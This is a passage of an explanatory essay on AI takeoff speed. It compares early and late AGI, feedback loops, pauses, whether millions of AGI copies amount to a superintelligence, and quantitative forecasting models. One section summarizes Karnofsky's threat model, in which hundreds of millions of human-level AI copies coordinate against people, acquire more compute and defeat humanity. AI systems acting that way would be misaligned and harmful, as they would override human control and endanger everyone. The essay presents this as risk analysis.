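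Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. The software loop drives a software intelligence explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI helps to build and run the factories that make chips. AI will probably automate the software loop first and the chip production loop last. Delays are shortest in the software loop, where developers only have to train a new model, and longest in the chip production loop, which requires new factories.

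If the software loop is strong enough, it can drive takeoff by itself. If each round of better algorithms makes the next round too much harder, the acceleration fades and may not return until AI can also improve chip technology. If even that isn't enough, the acceleration has to wait for chip production. Forethought therefore expects a takeoff in 2027 to depend largely on software, while later ones are more likely to depend mainly on chip production.

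The arrival date alone doesn't determine which feedback loop matters, because AI would presumably automate software research before factories in 2045 too. A better version of the argument is that if the software loop is strong, AI should set off an intelligence explosion soon after it can do most AI research, so a world that reaches the 2040s without one is more likely to have a weak software loop. This helps forecasters, but it doesn't mean that delaying AI would weaken the loop.

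A long delay could still slow takeoff if researchers used it to make improvements that AI would otherwise have made quickly. Suppose superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as AGI. If AGI arrives early and algorithms can still improve a thousandfold, AI can achieve the whole increase through software. If researchers have already found most of the improvements and only a tenfold gain is left, the other factor of 100 has to come from chips. That takes almost seven years if the total computing power of AI chips doubles every year, or 20 months if AI shortens the doubling time to three months.

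In this example, the late AGI's algorithms are closer to the best possible ones, whereas the reader of Altman's essay expected that of an early AGI. The reader was thinking of an AGI that comes late because it needs big computers. Forethought's 2045 world fits better with one that comes late because further progress is hard even after years of work on algorithms. Predicting takeoff speed from the arrival date therefore also requires knowing what caused the delay.

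### Fewer laboratories or better-prepared governments

Developers and governments could also slow takeoff on purpose, and Altman's other argument for an early AGI is that fewer of them would have to agree. In 2023 only a handful of companies worked at the frontier, and all of them were Western. If AGI takes longer, profits could attract new companies, staff could leave to found rivals, and others could catch up. Most of the leading companies also acknowledged the risks of AI, which later entrants may not. Training also took so much computing power that everyone could tell who was doing it, but that may change as chips and algorithms improve.

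Some of this reasoning also appears in a Forethought note. One author puts the chance that the United States rather than China wins the race to AGI at 95% if AI research is automated by 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. An agreement among American companies could therefore easily leave out the leading developer if automation comes as late as 2045.

But a small number of developers helps only if they want to coordinate. A reader of Altman's essay pointed out that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT probably brought AGI closer and made coordination harder, because competitors hurried to respond. The fewer-companies argument compares an early AGI with a late one but leaves out what companies do to make AGI come early. Companies that race to build AGI sooner may lose the willingness to cooperate that was supposed to make an early arrival safer.

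Governments would be better prepared for a late AGI. Forethought expects that by 2035, AI at least as good as today's will have been spreading through the economy for about a decade, so officials will be used to working with it and better able to adopt more advanced systems. In the 2027 world, few governments use AI widely, and no binding international agreement on advanced AI exists. If takeoff is also slower in the later worlds, governments would have more warning before they had to act, and people could use human-level AI systems they control to help respond.

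Both authors also think one country is less likely to gain enough of a lead to overpower all the others in the later worlds. One puts the chance at 90% for 2027, 75% for 2035 and 60% for 2045. The other's estimates for the United States and China add up to 95%, 85% and 85%. These are guesses, and both admit they might have ranked the three worlds differently on another day. The estimates are also partly based on the assumption of a slower takeoff, so they can't serve as separate evidence for one.

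An early arrival therefore makes coordination easier but leaves less time for it. A few companies could negotiate faster than many companies and two hostile governments. But in Forethought's 2027 scenario, they might have only months to do so, at a time when each could gain the most by continuing development.

### Does building sooner buy a slower transition?

Even if building AGI sooner did slow takeoff, it would leave less time before takeoff, so it makes sense only if time during takeoff is more valuable. There are good reasons to think it is, since researchers could study very powerful systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like, and governments usually respond to problems they can already see. In an essay on takeoff speeds, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord suggest that a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it,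 because concern would spread far beyond specialists. They conclude that people should push toward a slow takeoff whenever they can.

A reader of Altman's essay offered a comment by Christiano as the best argument for Altman's view. In it, Christiano calculated that losing a year now to gain half a year during takeoff breaks even if the later time is twice as valuable. He thought the later time was much more valuable, but he also thought that AI advances had probably shifted from net beneficial to net harmful around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. So he accepted the argument's main premise, but by 2023 he didn't think it justified hurrying.

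A more basic objection is that companies can bring AGI forward but can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, including how much further research superintelligence needs. One answer is that hurrying may still be a good bet for a company that doesn't know whether takeoff will be fast whatever anyone does. Suppose hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0% in a world where it will be, but raises it from 5% to 50% in a world where the overhang matters a lot. If both worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%.

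Nearly all of this gain comes from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%. If hurrying leads companies to buy more chips or makes them less willing to cooperate, the percentage could rise much less or even fall. The example shows that uncertainty about takeoff speed isn't by itself a reason to reject Altman's plan, but the example isn't evidence that the plan would work.

Developers could also slow takeoff more directly. Altman writes that they will probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects may at some point need to limit how fast their use of computing power grows. Such limits could work whether AGI came early or late, but it would be difficult to get companies to adopt them in time. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while it promises to behave well once climate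 change becomes a crisis. The essay warns that such a company would keep waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes. Byrnes thinks that in his scenario, a group far ahead of everyone else could prolong takeoff by months at best, if it kept its algorithms secret.

The dispute over pausing AI development involves the same mechanism in reverse. If a government pauses large training runs but chip production continues, developers can jump to much larger runs when the pause ends. Suppose hardware and algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and a six-month pause stops only the work on algorithms. When it ends, the new chips allow a sudden jump equal to three months of progress. People have gained six months with today's systems and lost three months with more advanced ones, so if time with the advanced systems is twice as valuable, the gain and loss cancel out. The pause would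 do worse if researchers kept improving algorithms in small experiments, because developers would then make up more of the missed progress at once.

A pause doesn't have to let unused chips pile up, however. Chip manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries, so a few of them could slow it for everyone. Companies also have less reason to buy AI chips while they can't train larger models. Limiting chip production as well as training runs would leave a much smaller overhang than limiting training runs alone. It would do little against the AI that Byrnes expects, which would run on gaming cards, because people already own plenty of them.

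## Whether many human-level systems together are a superintelligence

On the day its first AGI works, a developer could run as many copies as its chips allow, perhaps a million or more. If a million copies working together count as a superintelligence, the transition from AGI to superintelligence is immediate, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2045. If they don't count, the transition lasts until AI surpasses people in some other way, which could take months or decades.

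### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better than any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, as humans do compared with other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these to three ways a baker can improve: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

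Each form is best at different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually lead to the others. For example, a collective of human-level AIs could do the research that produces a quality superintelligence. Counting the collective itself as a superintelligence shortens the takeoff, because the takeoff then ends earlier, but it doesn't make that research any faster.

Bostrom's standard for a collective is high, because "any existing cognitive system" includes companies, governments and whole scientific fields. A group that outperforms one person, as most companies do, falls well short of it. The usual definition of superintelligence only requires a collective to surpass individual people, but unlike Bostrom's, it requires this even at tasks that are hard to divide up.

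### The case for counting a collective

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that human-level AI could be extremely powerful through numbers alone. He assumes that an AGI built around 2036 takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used to train it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked at Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He adds that the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

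Karnofsky concludes that such a population could defeat humanity if it coordinated against people, even if no copy were smarter than a person. He presents this as a danger that doesn't require superintelligence, so his argument shows that a collective could matter as much as a superintelligence, but not that it would be one.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to measure the group instead of its members. No single human was intelligent enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, but millions of people did it together by building up knowledge and culture that made the group far more capable. Ngo expects developers to copy an AGI to get more work out of it, and to connect the copies so they can share discoveries. However, human culture took thousands of generations to develop, so the comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that a collective can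 become much more capable than its members, but not that it does so immediately.

Shared learning could make this happen much faster for AI. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models were hard to use as employees because they didn't learn on the job. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then handing written notes to the next. Once a model can learn on the job, its copies could do many different jobs and combine what they learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks it might soon "functionally become a superintelligence" without better algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as well as people do.

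How this affects the length of takeoff depends on how AGI is defined. Human professionals constantly learn on the job, so an AI that can't do so isn't AGI in the full sense. If AGI requires this ability, a form of superintelligence could follow soon after. Under a weaker definition, takeoff includes the wait for AI that can learn on the job.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that the change might be slower if this kind of learning takes a lot of computation. He expected developers to soon use 10^27 operations in a single training run, thousands of times what a human brain may perform in a lifetime. With that much computation, an AI that learned as much from each experience as a person does, using the same amount of computation, would become vastly superhuman almost at once. He inferred that AI will probably either learn less from each experience or need more computation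 to learn as much. Patel expects developers to release a flawed early version, so the benefits of pooling knowledge may build up gradually.

The best-known image of an AI collective is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in a 2024 essay and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It consists of millions of copies of an AI system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, that can work separately or together. Each copy is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so the country has an advantage in quality as well as in number and speed, and it starts well above AGI. It could easily be a superintelligence even if a million copies of an ordinary professional would not be.

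### Corporations and ten thousand physicists

Companies are already collectives of human-level minds, but AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes them as superintelligent only in a limited sense. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because its employees can split this work into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. And ten thousand average physicists together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed because he thought at a higher level.

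Organizations can also react more slowly than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but no faster than anyone else could. Any intelligence the company adds comes from the procedures and incentives it set up, perhaps months or years earlier.

A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* proposes a stricter test, which is whether even experts should assume that a system's strange-looking decisions are good. A grandmaster should assume this about a modern chess program's moves, but nobody has to assume it about a company's decisions. Share prices often rise when a company fires its chief executive, because investors could already see the mistakes. A reply points out that the test is relative, so an institution might still pass it when compared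 with a less capable group. The share-price example is a good reason to doubt that companies are superintelligent, but a better-run collective could make far fewer obvious mistakes.

One commenter on the reading-group guide raises a harder problem from the history of science, arguing that larger populations haven't produced more geniuses. Athens had Aristotle when it probably had only a few hundred intellectuals, and Newton lived when Europe had fewer than 200 million people. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances would have stayed about the same.

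This calculation probably understates progress because it relies on lists of significant advances. As another commenter pointed out, people who judge importance pick out the top-level discoveries and overlook the many layers of work beneath them. The calculation also implies that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without slowing down, which is hard to believe.

Even a milder decline matters for AI, but its cause matters more. The first commenter blames poor organization, since scientists can read only so much and miss most of what their colleagues produce. Others think that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said early experiments needed little more than a sheet and a few wires. A few years later, a publishable result might require a flawless stack of two graphene sheets and a layer of boron nitride,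 with wires in exact positions. AI copies might avoid the problem if the cause is poor organization, but if the remaining discoveries are harder, a million copies will find them hard too. One participant conceded that the evidence fits either explanation.

### What copies can do that employees can't

A company can't duplicate its best engineer, so it has to find and train new people, who have their own goals and take much of what they know with them when they leave. Digital minds could avoid many of these problems. Bostrom expects that people could copy them cheaply, that the copies could share goals as a result, and that some kinds of AI could share memories directly. Ngo adds that a collective of AIs could redesign its own way of working, and that its members could exchange data much faster than people can talk.

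But Ngo also thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because the parts of a single brain work together more efficiently. Better communication would narrow this gap but might not close it.

Copying also removes the variety that can give a group an advantage. In experiments, groups of people usually outperform individuals. AI Impacts suggests this may be because members have different skills, catch each other's errors, and make random mistakes that cancel out when their answers are averaged. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million answers may be little better than ten. Amodei suggests that groups of copies might get extra training for particular tasks, which would restore some of the variety.

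None of this helps the ten thousand physicists, who fail because of how well each one thinks rather than how they are organized. But the comparison depends on the assumption that they are average. A developer chooses which mind to copy, and ten thousand Einsteins might do very well. AGI that matches typical professionals would therefore produce a very different collective from AGI that matches the best scientist in every field, even though people might call both human-level.

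### Counting the copies

*Counting AGIs*, a post that compares estimates of the first AGI population, divides the available computing power by the amount that one AGI needs. For a language model, Davidson estimates that amount from the text it produces. The model writes in tokens, which are pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every active parameter. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. This gives a simple formula:

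Copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

For example, a developer with 3 × 10^19 usable operations per second could run 1.5 million copies of an AGI with 10^12 active parameters. This assumes that a copy has to produce 10 tokens per second to keep up with a person, which takes 2 × 10^13 operations per second. The computing power is roughly what *Counting AGIs* infers for a developer that took 100 days to carry out the largest training run the paper projected for 2025. The parameter count is only a round guess, since nobody knows how large the first AGI will be.

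The result also depends on how many tokens a person's work takes. Davidson uses 10 tokens per second as a generous allowance for thinking, writing and speaking. People type only about 1.2 tokens per second, and at that rate the same chips could run 12.5 million copies. At Davidson's rate, if the AI needed 100 tokens for each one a person needs, because it made many mistakes and had to correct them, the developer could run only 15,000 copies.

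Real estimates vary just as widely. In October 2025, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated about seven million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. When Epoch AI compared the tokens from OpenAI's models with the speed of human thought, it got 80 million workers. When it used the number of tokens that GPT-5 needed for METR's software tasks, it got 2.4 million to 24 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate for the human brain gives only about 100,000, which is 1/800 of the 80 million estimate.

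### The parallelization penalty

A million copies won't do a million times the work of one, because they will duplicate each other's efforts, wait for each other's results and spend time communicating. A simple model of this loss is that N workers do the work of N^p people working alone, where p is between zero and one. Nothing is lost if p is one, and extra workers add nothing if p is zero. The commenter's history of science would imply that p is close to zero.

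| Copies | Work done if p = 0.5 | Work done if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 120 researchers | 840 researchers |
| 1.5 million | 1,200 researchers | 21,000 researchers |
| 300 million | 17,000 researchers | 860,000 researchers |

These exponents are assumptions. The table also makes the copies look weaker than they are, because it compares them with a researcher working alone, and human organizations also get diminishing returns from adding people. Epoch AI estimated that frontier AI companies had around 10,000 employees. If 1.5 million copies had the same exponent as those employees, they would do 12 times as much work at an exponent of 0.5, or 33 times as much at 0.7. That could speed up AI research a great deal, although it is far less than the 150-fold difference in numbers.

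If AI copies work together better than people do, their exponent is higher. For 1.5 million copies, each increase of 0.1 in the exponent multiplies the work they do by about four, which is about the same gain as having ten times as many copies. Whether the first AGIs will be a collective superintelligence therefore depends as much on how well they cooperate as on how many there are.

### Why speed escapes the penalty

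A faster mind avoids this loss because it doesn't have to share the work. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person, but one person thinking ten times as fast could find it in a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. Work that benefits from people with different knowledge may be an exception, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

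The developer in the illustration could use the same number of operations to run 30,000 copies at 50 times human speed instead of 1.5 million at human speed. With an exponent of 0.5, the faster copies would do the work of about 8,700 researchers instead of 1,200, roughly a sevenfold gain. With an exponent of 0.7, which assumes that copies cooperate more easily, they would do the work of about 68,000 instead of 21,000, roughly a threefold gain.

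Hardware limits how far a company can trade copies for speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If many copies share the chip, one read can serve them all. If fewer copies run faster, the chip has to read the parameters more often for the same amount of work, and its processors may sit idle while they wait. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean (2025) therefore estimates the number of AI researchers from memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data, instead of from the number of operations they can perform. He forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power, mostly with specialized chips. This forecast depends on the scenario's rapid progress, and the copies in that scenario are already superintelligent.

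A fast mind may also have to wait for laboratory equipment, other software or people. In AI research, it has to wait for experiments, which run on the same kind of chips as the AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes from this that if an AI that does research has no better ideas than the best human researcher, an AI company should run no copies of it and use the chips for experiments.

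This holds only if people already have more good ideas than the company can test. In that case, more human-level researchers add little, and the company needs better judgment about which experiments to run. But copies could also write code or find ways to test ideas with less computing power, and running them may not take many chips away from experiments. Dean expects the leading company to use 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 5 to 10% to run its AIs. With 6% of its chips, the developer in the illustration could run 90,000 copies, which would do the work of about 300 researchers at an exponent of 0.5 or 2,900 at 0.7.

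### How the arrival date changes the count

If AGI arrives later, more chips will probably exist, so developers could run more copies from the start. *Counting AGIs* extends Epoch AI's projections of training runs and infers that a leading developer's computing power could rise about 780-fold from 2025 to 2030, and about another ninefold by 2035. How many more copies this allows depends on how much computing power each one needs. The table starts from an AGI with 10^12 active parameters in 2025 and compares three assumptions.

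| Computation needed to run one copy | AGI in 2025 | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.4 million | 1.1 billion | 10 billion |
| Grows with the square root of training computation | 1.4 million | 39 million | 120 million |
| Grows in proportion to training computation | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 million |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes roughly constant running costs because algorithms keep getting more efficient. Davidson's extrapolation matches the square-root row, since he expects a model with ten times as many parameters to need about 100 times as much training computation. *Counting AGIs* finds the proportional assumption the hardest to justify. A later AGI would therefore probably come with more copies, but perhaps dozens of times as many instead of thousands. The parallelization penalty would shrink the difference further,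 since at an exponent of 0.5, 780 times as many copies do only 28 times as much work.

If AGI is very hard to train, it would arrive late but with an enormous workforce. Davidson considers an AGI that takes 10^36 operations to train and 10^16 operations per second to run. A world with enough computing power to train it could run about three trillion copies on AI software research. A workforce that large counts against the argument that late AGI would come with a slow takeoff. Karnofsky likewise notes that assuming a date later than 2036 would increase his figure.

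An early AGI could also need an unusual amount of computation to run. Developers can make AI more capable with larger training runs, or by letting it think for longer before it answers. If they rely on long thinking to reach human level sooner, each copy will need more computation. An AGI that needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would reduce the 1.5 million copies in the illustration to 1,500, and its developer would still depend on people for much of its research. If the computation needed per copy then fell tenfold each year, the developer would need three years to reach 1.5 million copies on the same chips.

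A developer could shorten that wait by getting more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that other organizations use most of the world's AI computing power. But rival developers would want the same chips, and a government that considered AGI a matter of national security might restrict who could use them.

### One sequence of events, three takeoff lengths

Suppose AGI arrives in January 2030, but is so expensive that its developer can run only 1,500 copies. By January 2032, the developer can run 100 million copies, which together outperform any existing organization in many fields. In January 2034, a single system surpasses the best people at virtually every task. The takeoff took no time if any large group of AGIs counts as a superintelligence, two years by Bostrom's standard for a collective, and four years if a single system must surpass the best people.

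The disagreement is even larger if progress stops. *Counting AGIs* describes an "AI coldsnap", in which AI stays near human level for years after AGI arrives. This could happen if research reached a plateau, governments paused development, or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. Someone who counts a collective of AGIs as a superintelligence could say takeoff was already over, while someone who requires a higher quality of intelligence would say it never happened. Either way, a hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to nearly doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

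Aschenbrenner (2024) avoids this ambiguity by treating the collective as the cause of superintelligence. He expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, which would produce vastly superhuman systems. Takeoff on his account lasts as long as the collective needs to build something much better than its members. Its length is therefore an empirical question that depends on how much the research speeds up, whereas it would be zero by definition if the collective itself counted as a superintelligence.

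### Which tasks a collective could do

A million copies of a typical professional would immediately be superhuman at some tasks but no better than one professional at others.

| Kind of task | Would the collective be superhuman? |
|---|---|
| Many separate jobs, such as preparing tax returns | Yes, from the first day |
| Large projects with separable parts, such as designing a phone | Yes compared with one person; compared with a company, only if it has more workers or coordinates them better |
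| Work that combines knowledge from many professions | Yes, if the copies can pool what they learn |
| Long chains of steps with a short deadline, such as writing an operating system in a minute | Only if each copy is also very fast |
| Research that has to wait for experiments | Only slightly, unless the copies choose better experiments |
| Ideas beyond any member's ability, such as general relativity for average physicists | Probably not |

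Repeated attempts could sometimes make up for a lack of individual brilliance. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of finding a difficult proof, 1.5 million independent attempts would have about a 78% chance of finding it. But copies of the same model don't make fully independent attempts, and somebody has to recognize the right answer. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but to find a new theory of physics, the collective might have to pick one good idea from among a million bad ones, which could take the insight its members lack.

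A collective of ordinary professionals would therefore fall short of superintelligence as usually defined. If its members ran at 50 times human speed, it could do much more of the work that must be done in sequence, but it might still miss discoveries that require a better mind. If so, the transition to superintelligence would last until the collective, or the people working with it, could build such a mind.

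## Formal models that forecast both the date and the speed

Several researchers have built models that simulate AI progress from assumptions about chips, algorithms and research. Each run gives both a date for human-level AI and a length for the takeoff, so anyone can change an assumption and see whether the two move together.

### Martin's equation

The simplest of these models is a single differential equation. In *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), Sammy Martin starts from Bostrom's idea that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort people put into improving it, divided by how strongly it resists improvement. Computing speed has grown exponentially under roughly constant effort, so Martin assumes that resistance falls as the system gets better. If I is the AI's intelligence and c is the effort that comes from people, the rate of growth is

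dI/dt = cI + f(I) × I²

The first term is ordinary exponential progress. The second is the AI's contribution to its own improvement, where f(I) is the share of its intelligence that it can usefully apply to that work. This share rises from zero to one along an S-shaped curve centered on the intelligence level that Martin identifies with AGI. A parameter d sets the curve's steepness. If d is infinite, the share jumps from zero to one at AGI, as in Bostrom's original scenario. A second parameter, s, multiplies the share and so sets the overall strength of self-improvement.

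In Martin's runs, AGI arrives at time 1.5 (in arbitrary units) when d is 0.5, and after time 2 when the change is sudden. Solving the equation with c at 1, a starting intelligence of 0.5 and AGI at 4 gives about the same dates. It also gives the time from AGI until intelligence becomes infinite, which in this model is a finite time.

| Onset of self-improvement | Strength (s) | AGI arrives at | Time from AGI to infinity |
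|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (d = 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Sudden | 1 | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Gradual (d = 0.5) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| Sudden | 2 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

A sudden onset delays AGI by 0.6 but shortens the period after AGI by only 0.05, so in this model the fixed-difficulty argument applies almost entirely to the date. Doubling the strength of self-improvement roughly halves the time after AGI. When the onset is gradual, this doubling also brings AGI forward, because AI is already doing some of the work. The same equation can therefore produce a fast takeoff with either a late or an early AGI, depending on which parameter changes.

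The delay in the sudden world also depends on AGI needing the same level of intelligence in both worlds. If AGI in the sudden world needed a level of only about 2.2 instead of 4, both worlds would reach it at the same time.

Martin also checked his model against Christiano's test, which is whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. With strong self-improvement and an initial doubling time of 23 years, successive doublings in a gradual run take nine years, four years and about one year. In the sudden run, two doublings take 23 years each and the next takes about a year. Martin calls it irresponsible to apply these numbers to the real economy. Intelligence isn't a single quantity, and the equation allows it to become infinite.

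### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model replaces Martin's abstract measure of intelligence with effective compute. As he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, it extends the "biological anchors" report that Cotra wrote in 2020. Her report has three inputs: the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and growth in the largest training run. AGI arrives when

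dollars spent on the run × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms = training requirement

Cotra's report assumed that hardware and algorithms would improve at steady rates. In Davidson's model, their progress depends on how much research goes into them, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI also does part of the research before AGI, and its share grows as effective compute rises 10,000-fold from the 20% system to AGI. In his simulations, AI's help shortens the time between the two by a factor of about 2.5.

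Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and possibly 100-fold. AI would cross the gap in 5.7 years at the fivefold rate and in two years at the 100-fold rate. Faster growth in spending, chips or algorithms also makes the period begin sooner, so it both brings AGI forward and shortens the takeoff.

The estimate also depends on which tasks he counts. The chance of a takeoff under three years falls from about 50% to 30% if he measures the time AI takes to go from automating 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, instead of in the whole economy. He expects AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so this period starts earlier, when less of that research is automated and progress is slower.

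The model quantifies both arguments from difficulty. At a fixed training requirement, a takeoff two years shorter goes with AGI arriving three years later, so the 20% system arrives five years later. Davidson gives higher odds of a short takeoff when AGI needs only about 10^31 operations, but those odds are partly his own judgment. He adjusted the model's results because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and some delays in developing and deploying AI.

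With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, his model predicted AGI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model, with updated data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The updated growth rates also imply a shorter takeoff if the gap between the 20% system and AGI hasn't changed. But neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models are good at forecasting what happens after AI fully automates its own research.

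### The arithmetic of a software intelligence explosion

The period after full automation depends on whether each improvement in AI takes less time than the one before. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research. But people and machines find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as much labor is available to do it. The ratio of one doubling time to the previous one is therefore

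b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is one, the extra work and the extra labor cancel out, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is two, b is about 0.7 and each doubling takes 30% less time than the last. Progress then accelerates without any new chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below one, b is above one and each doubling takes longer.

Small differences in b add up quickly. The table shows how long ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took three months.

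| Ratio of successive doubling times (b) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months |
| 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years |

If b stayed at 0.7 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into the same ten months, which can't happen. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that equations of this kind leave out how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Developers have to train a new model before it can help design the next one. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten this cycle further. If each cycle produced one doubling and none could take less than two months, the first row of the table would rise from 10 months to 21. Growth would still be fast, but only exponential after the second doubling.

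The explosion also stops when algorithms approach the best that are possible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden simulate both its speed and its size. They base their estimate of r mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. To estimate how far software could still improve, Davidson interviewed people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In the comments on the post about the simulation, he concedes that this limit is much more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. The limit has little effect on when AGI arrives, so it could make takeoffs differ even if AGI arrived on the same date.

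### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* first used a fairly simple takeoff model, with a series of milestones from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each step, the model takes an estimate of how long today's researchers would need without AI help and divides it by how much AI would speed up the work at that stage. For example, a step that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times as fast on average. The model holds computing power fixed and uses values of r between 1.56 and 2.77, which give values of b between 0.64 and 0.78, with b at about 0.7 for the median settings.

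In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this with a model that also forecasts the date. It has three stages:

- The first ends with the automated coder. The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, and projects how it will grow with effective compute. The forecaster guesses what horizon an automated coder needs.
- The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. From then on, human researchers add nothing.
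- The third ends with superintelligence. Its length depends on how quickly AI that does all the research can improve itself.

The same equations run through all three stages. Software efficiency, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

The number β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Throughput is how many experiments a company completes, and it depends on chips and coding labor. The model applies a parallelization penalty with an exponent of 0.5 to coding labor, so N coders count as roughly the square root of N. Research taste is how much a company learns from each experiment, and it rises with effective compute.

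To see whether takeoff would accelerate, the forecasters ask what would happen after full automation if only taste improved, with no extra chips or coding. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Better taste speeds up research, while harder problems slow it down by an amount that depends on β. Each doubling takes b = 2^(β/m) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, so doublings get faster if m is larger than β. With Lifland's median settings, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

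Lifland is very uncertain about these numbers. In 38% of his runs, b is below one, and in 17% it is at most 0.7, as aggressive as the model behind *AI 2027*. Runs with b above one can still reach superintelligence within a few years, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. Overall, 26% of runs go from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds chip factories or automates the wider economy.

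### The link between early dates and fast takeoffs

The runs also provide direct evidence that early arrival is correlated with a low b. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b as low as in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all runs. A run with a b that low is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as a run with a higher b. Yet b is higher than in *AI 2027* in almost two thirds of the early runs.

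The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for this correlation. First, some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. If research speeds up a lot when AI takes over part of it, the superhuman coder arrives sooner and progress after that is also faster. Second, the forecasters built correlations between certain parameters into the model. They assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly with effective compute, its research taste probably does too.

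The second reason is an assumption built into the model. It may well be correct, since coding and research taste could both depend on how well AI learns in general. But if coding improves quickly because programs are easy to test, taste could lag behind, because nobody can check a choice of research direction until the research is done. Readers can't tell from the two percentages how much of the correlation would remain without this assumption.

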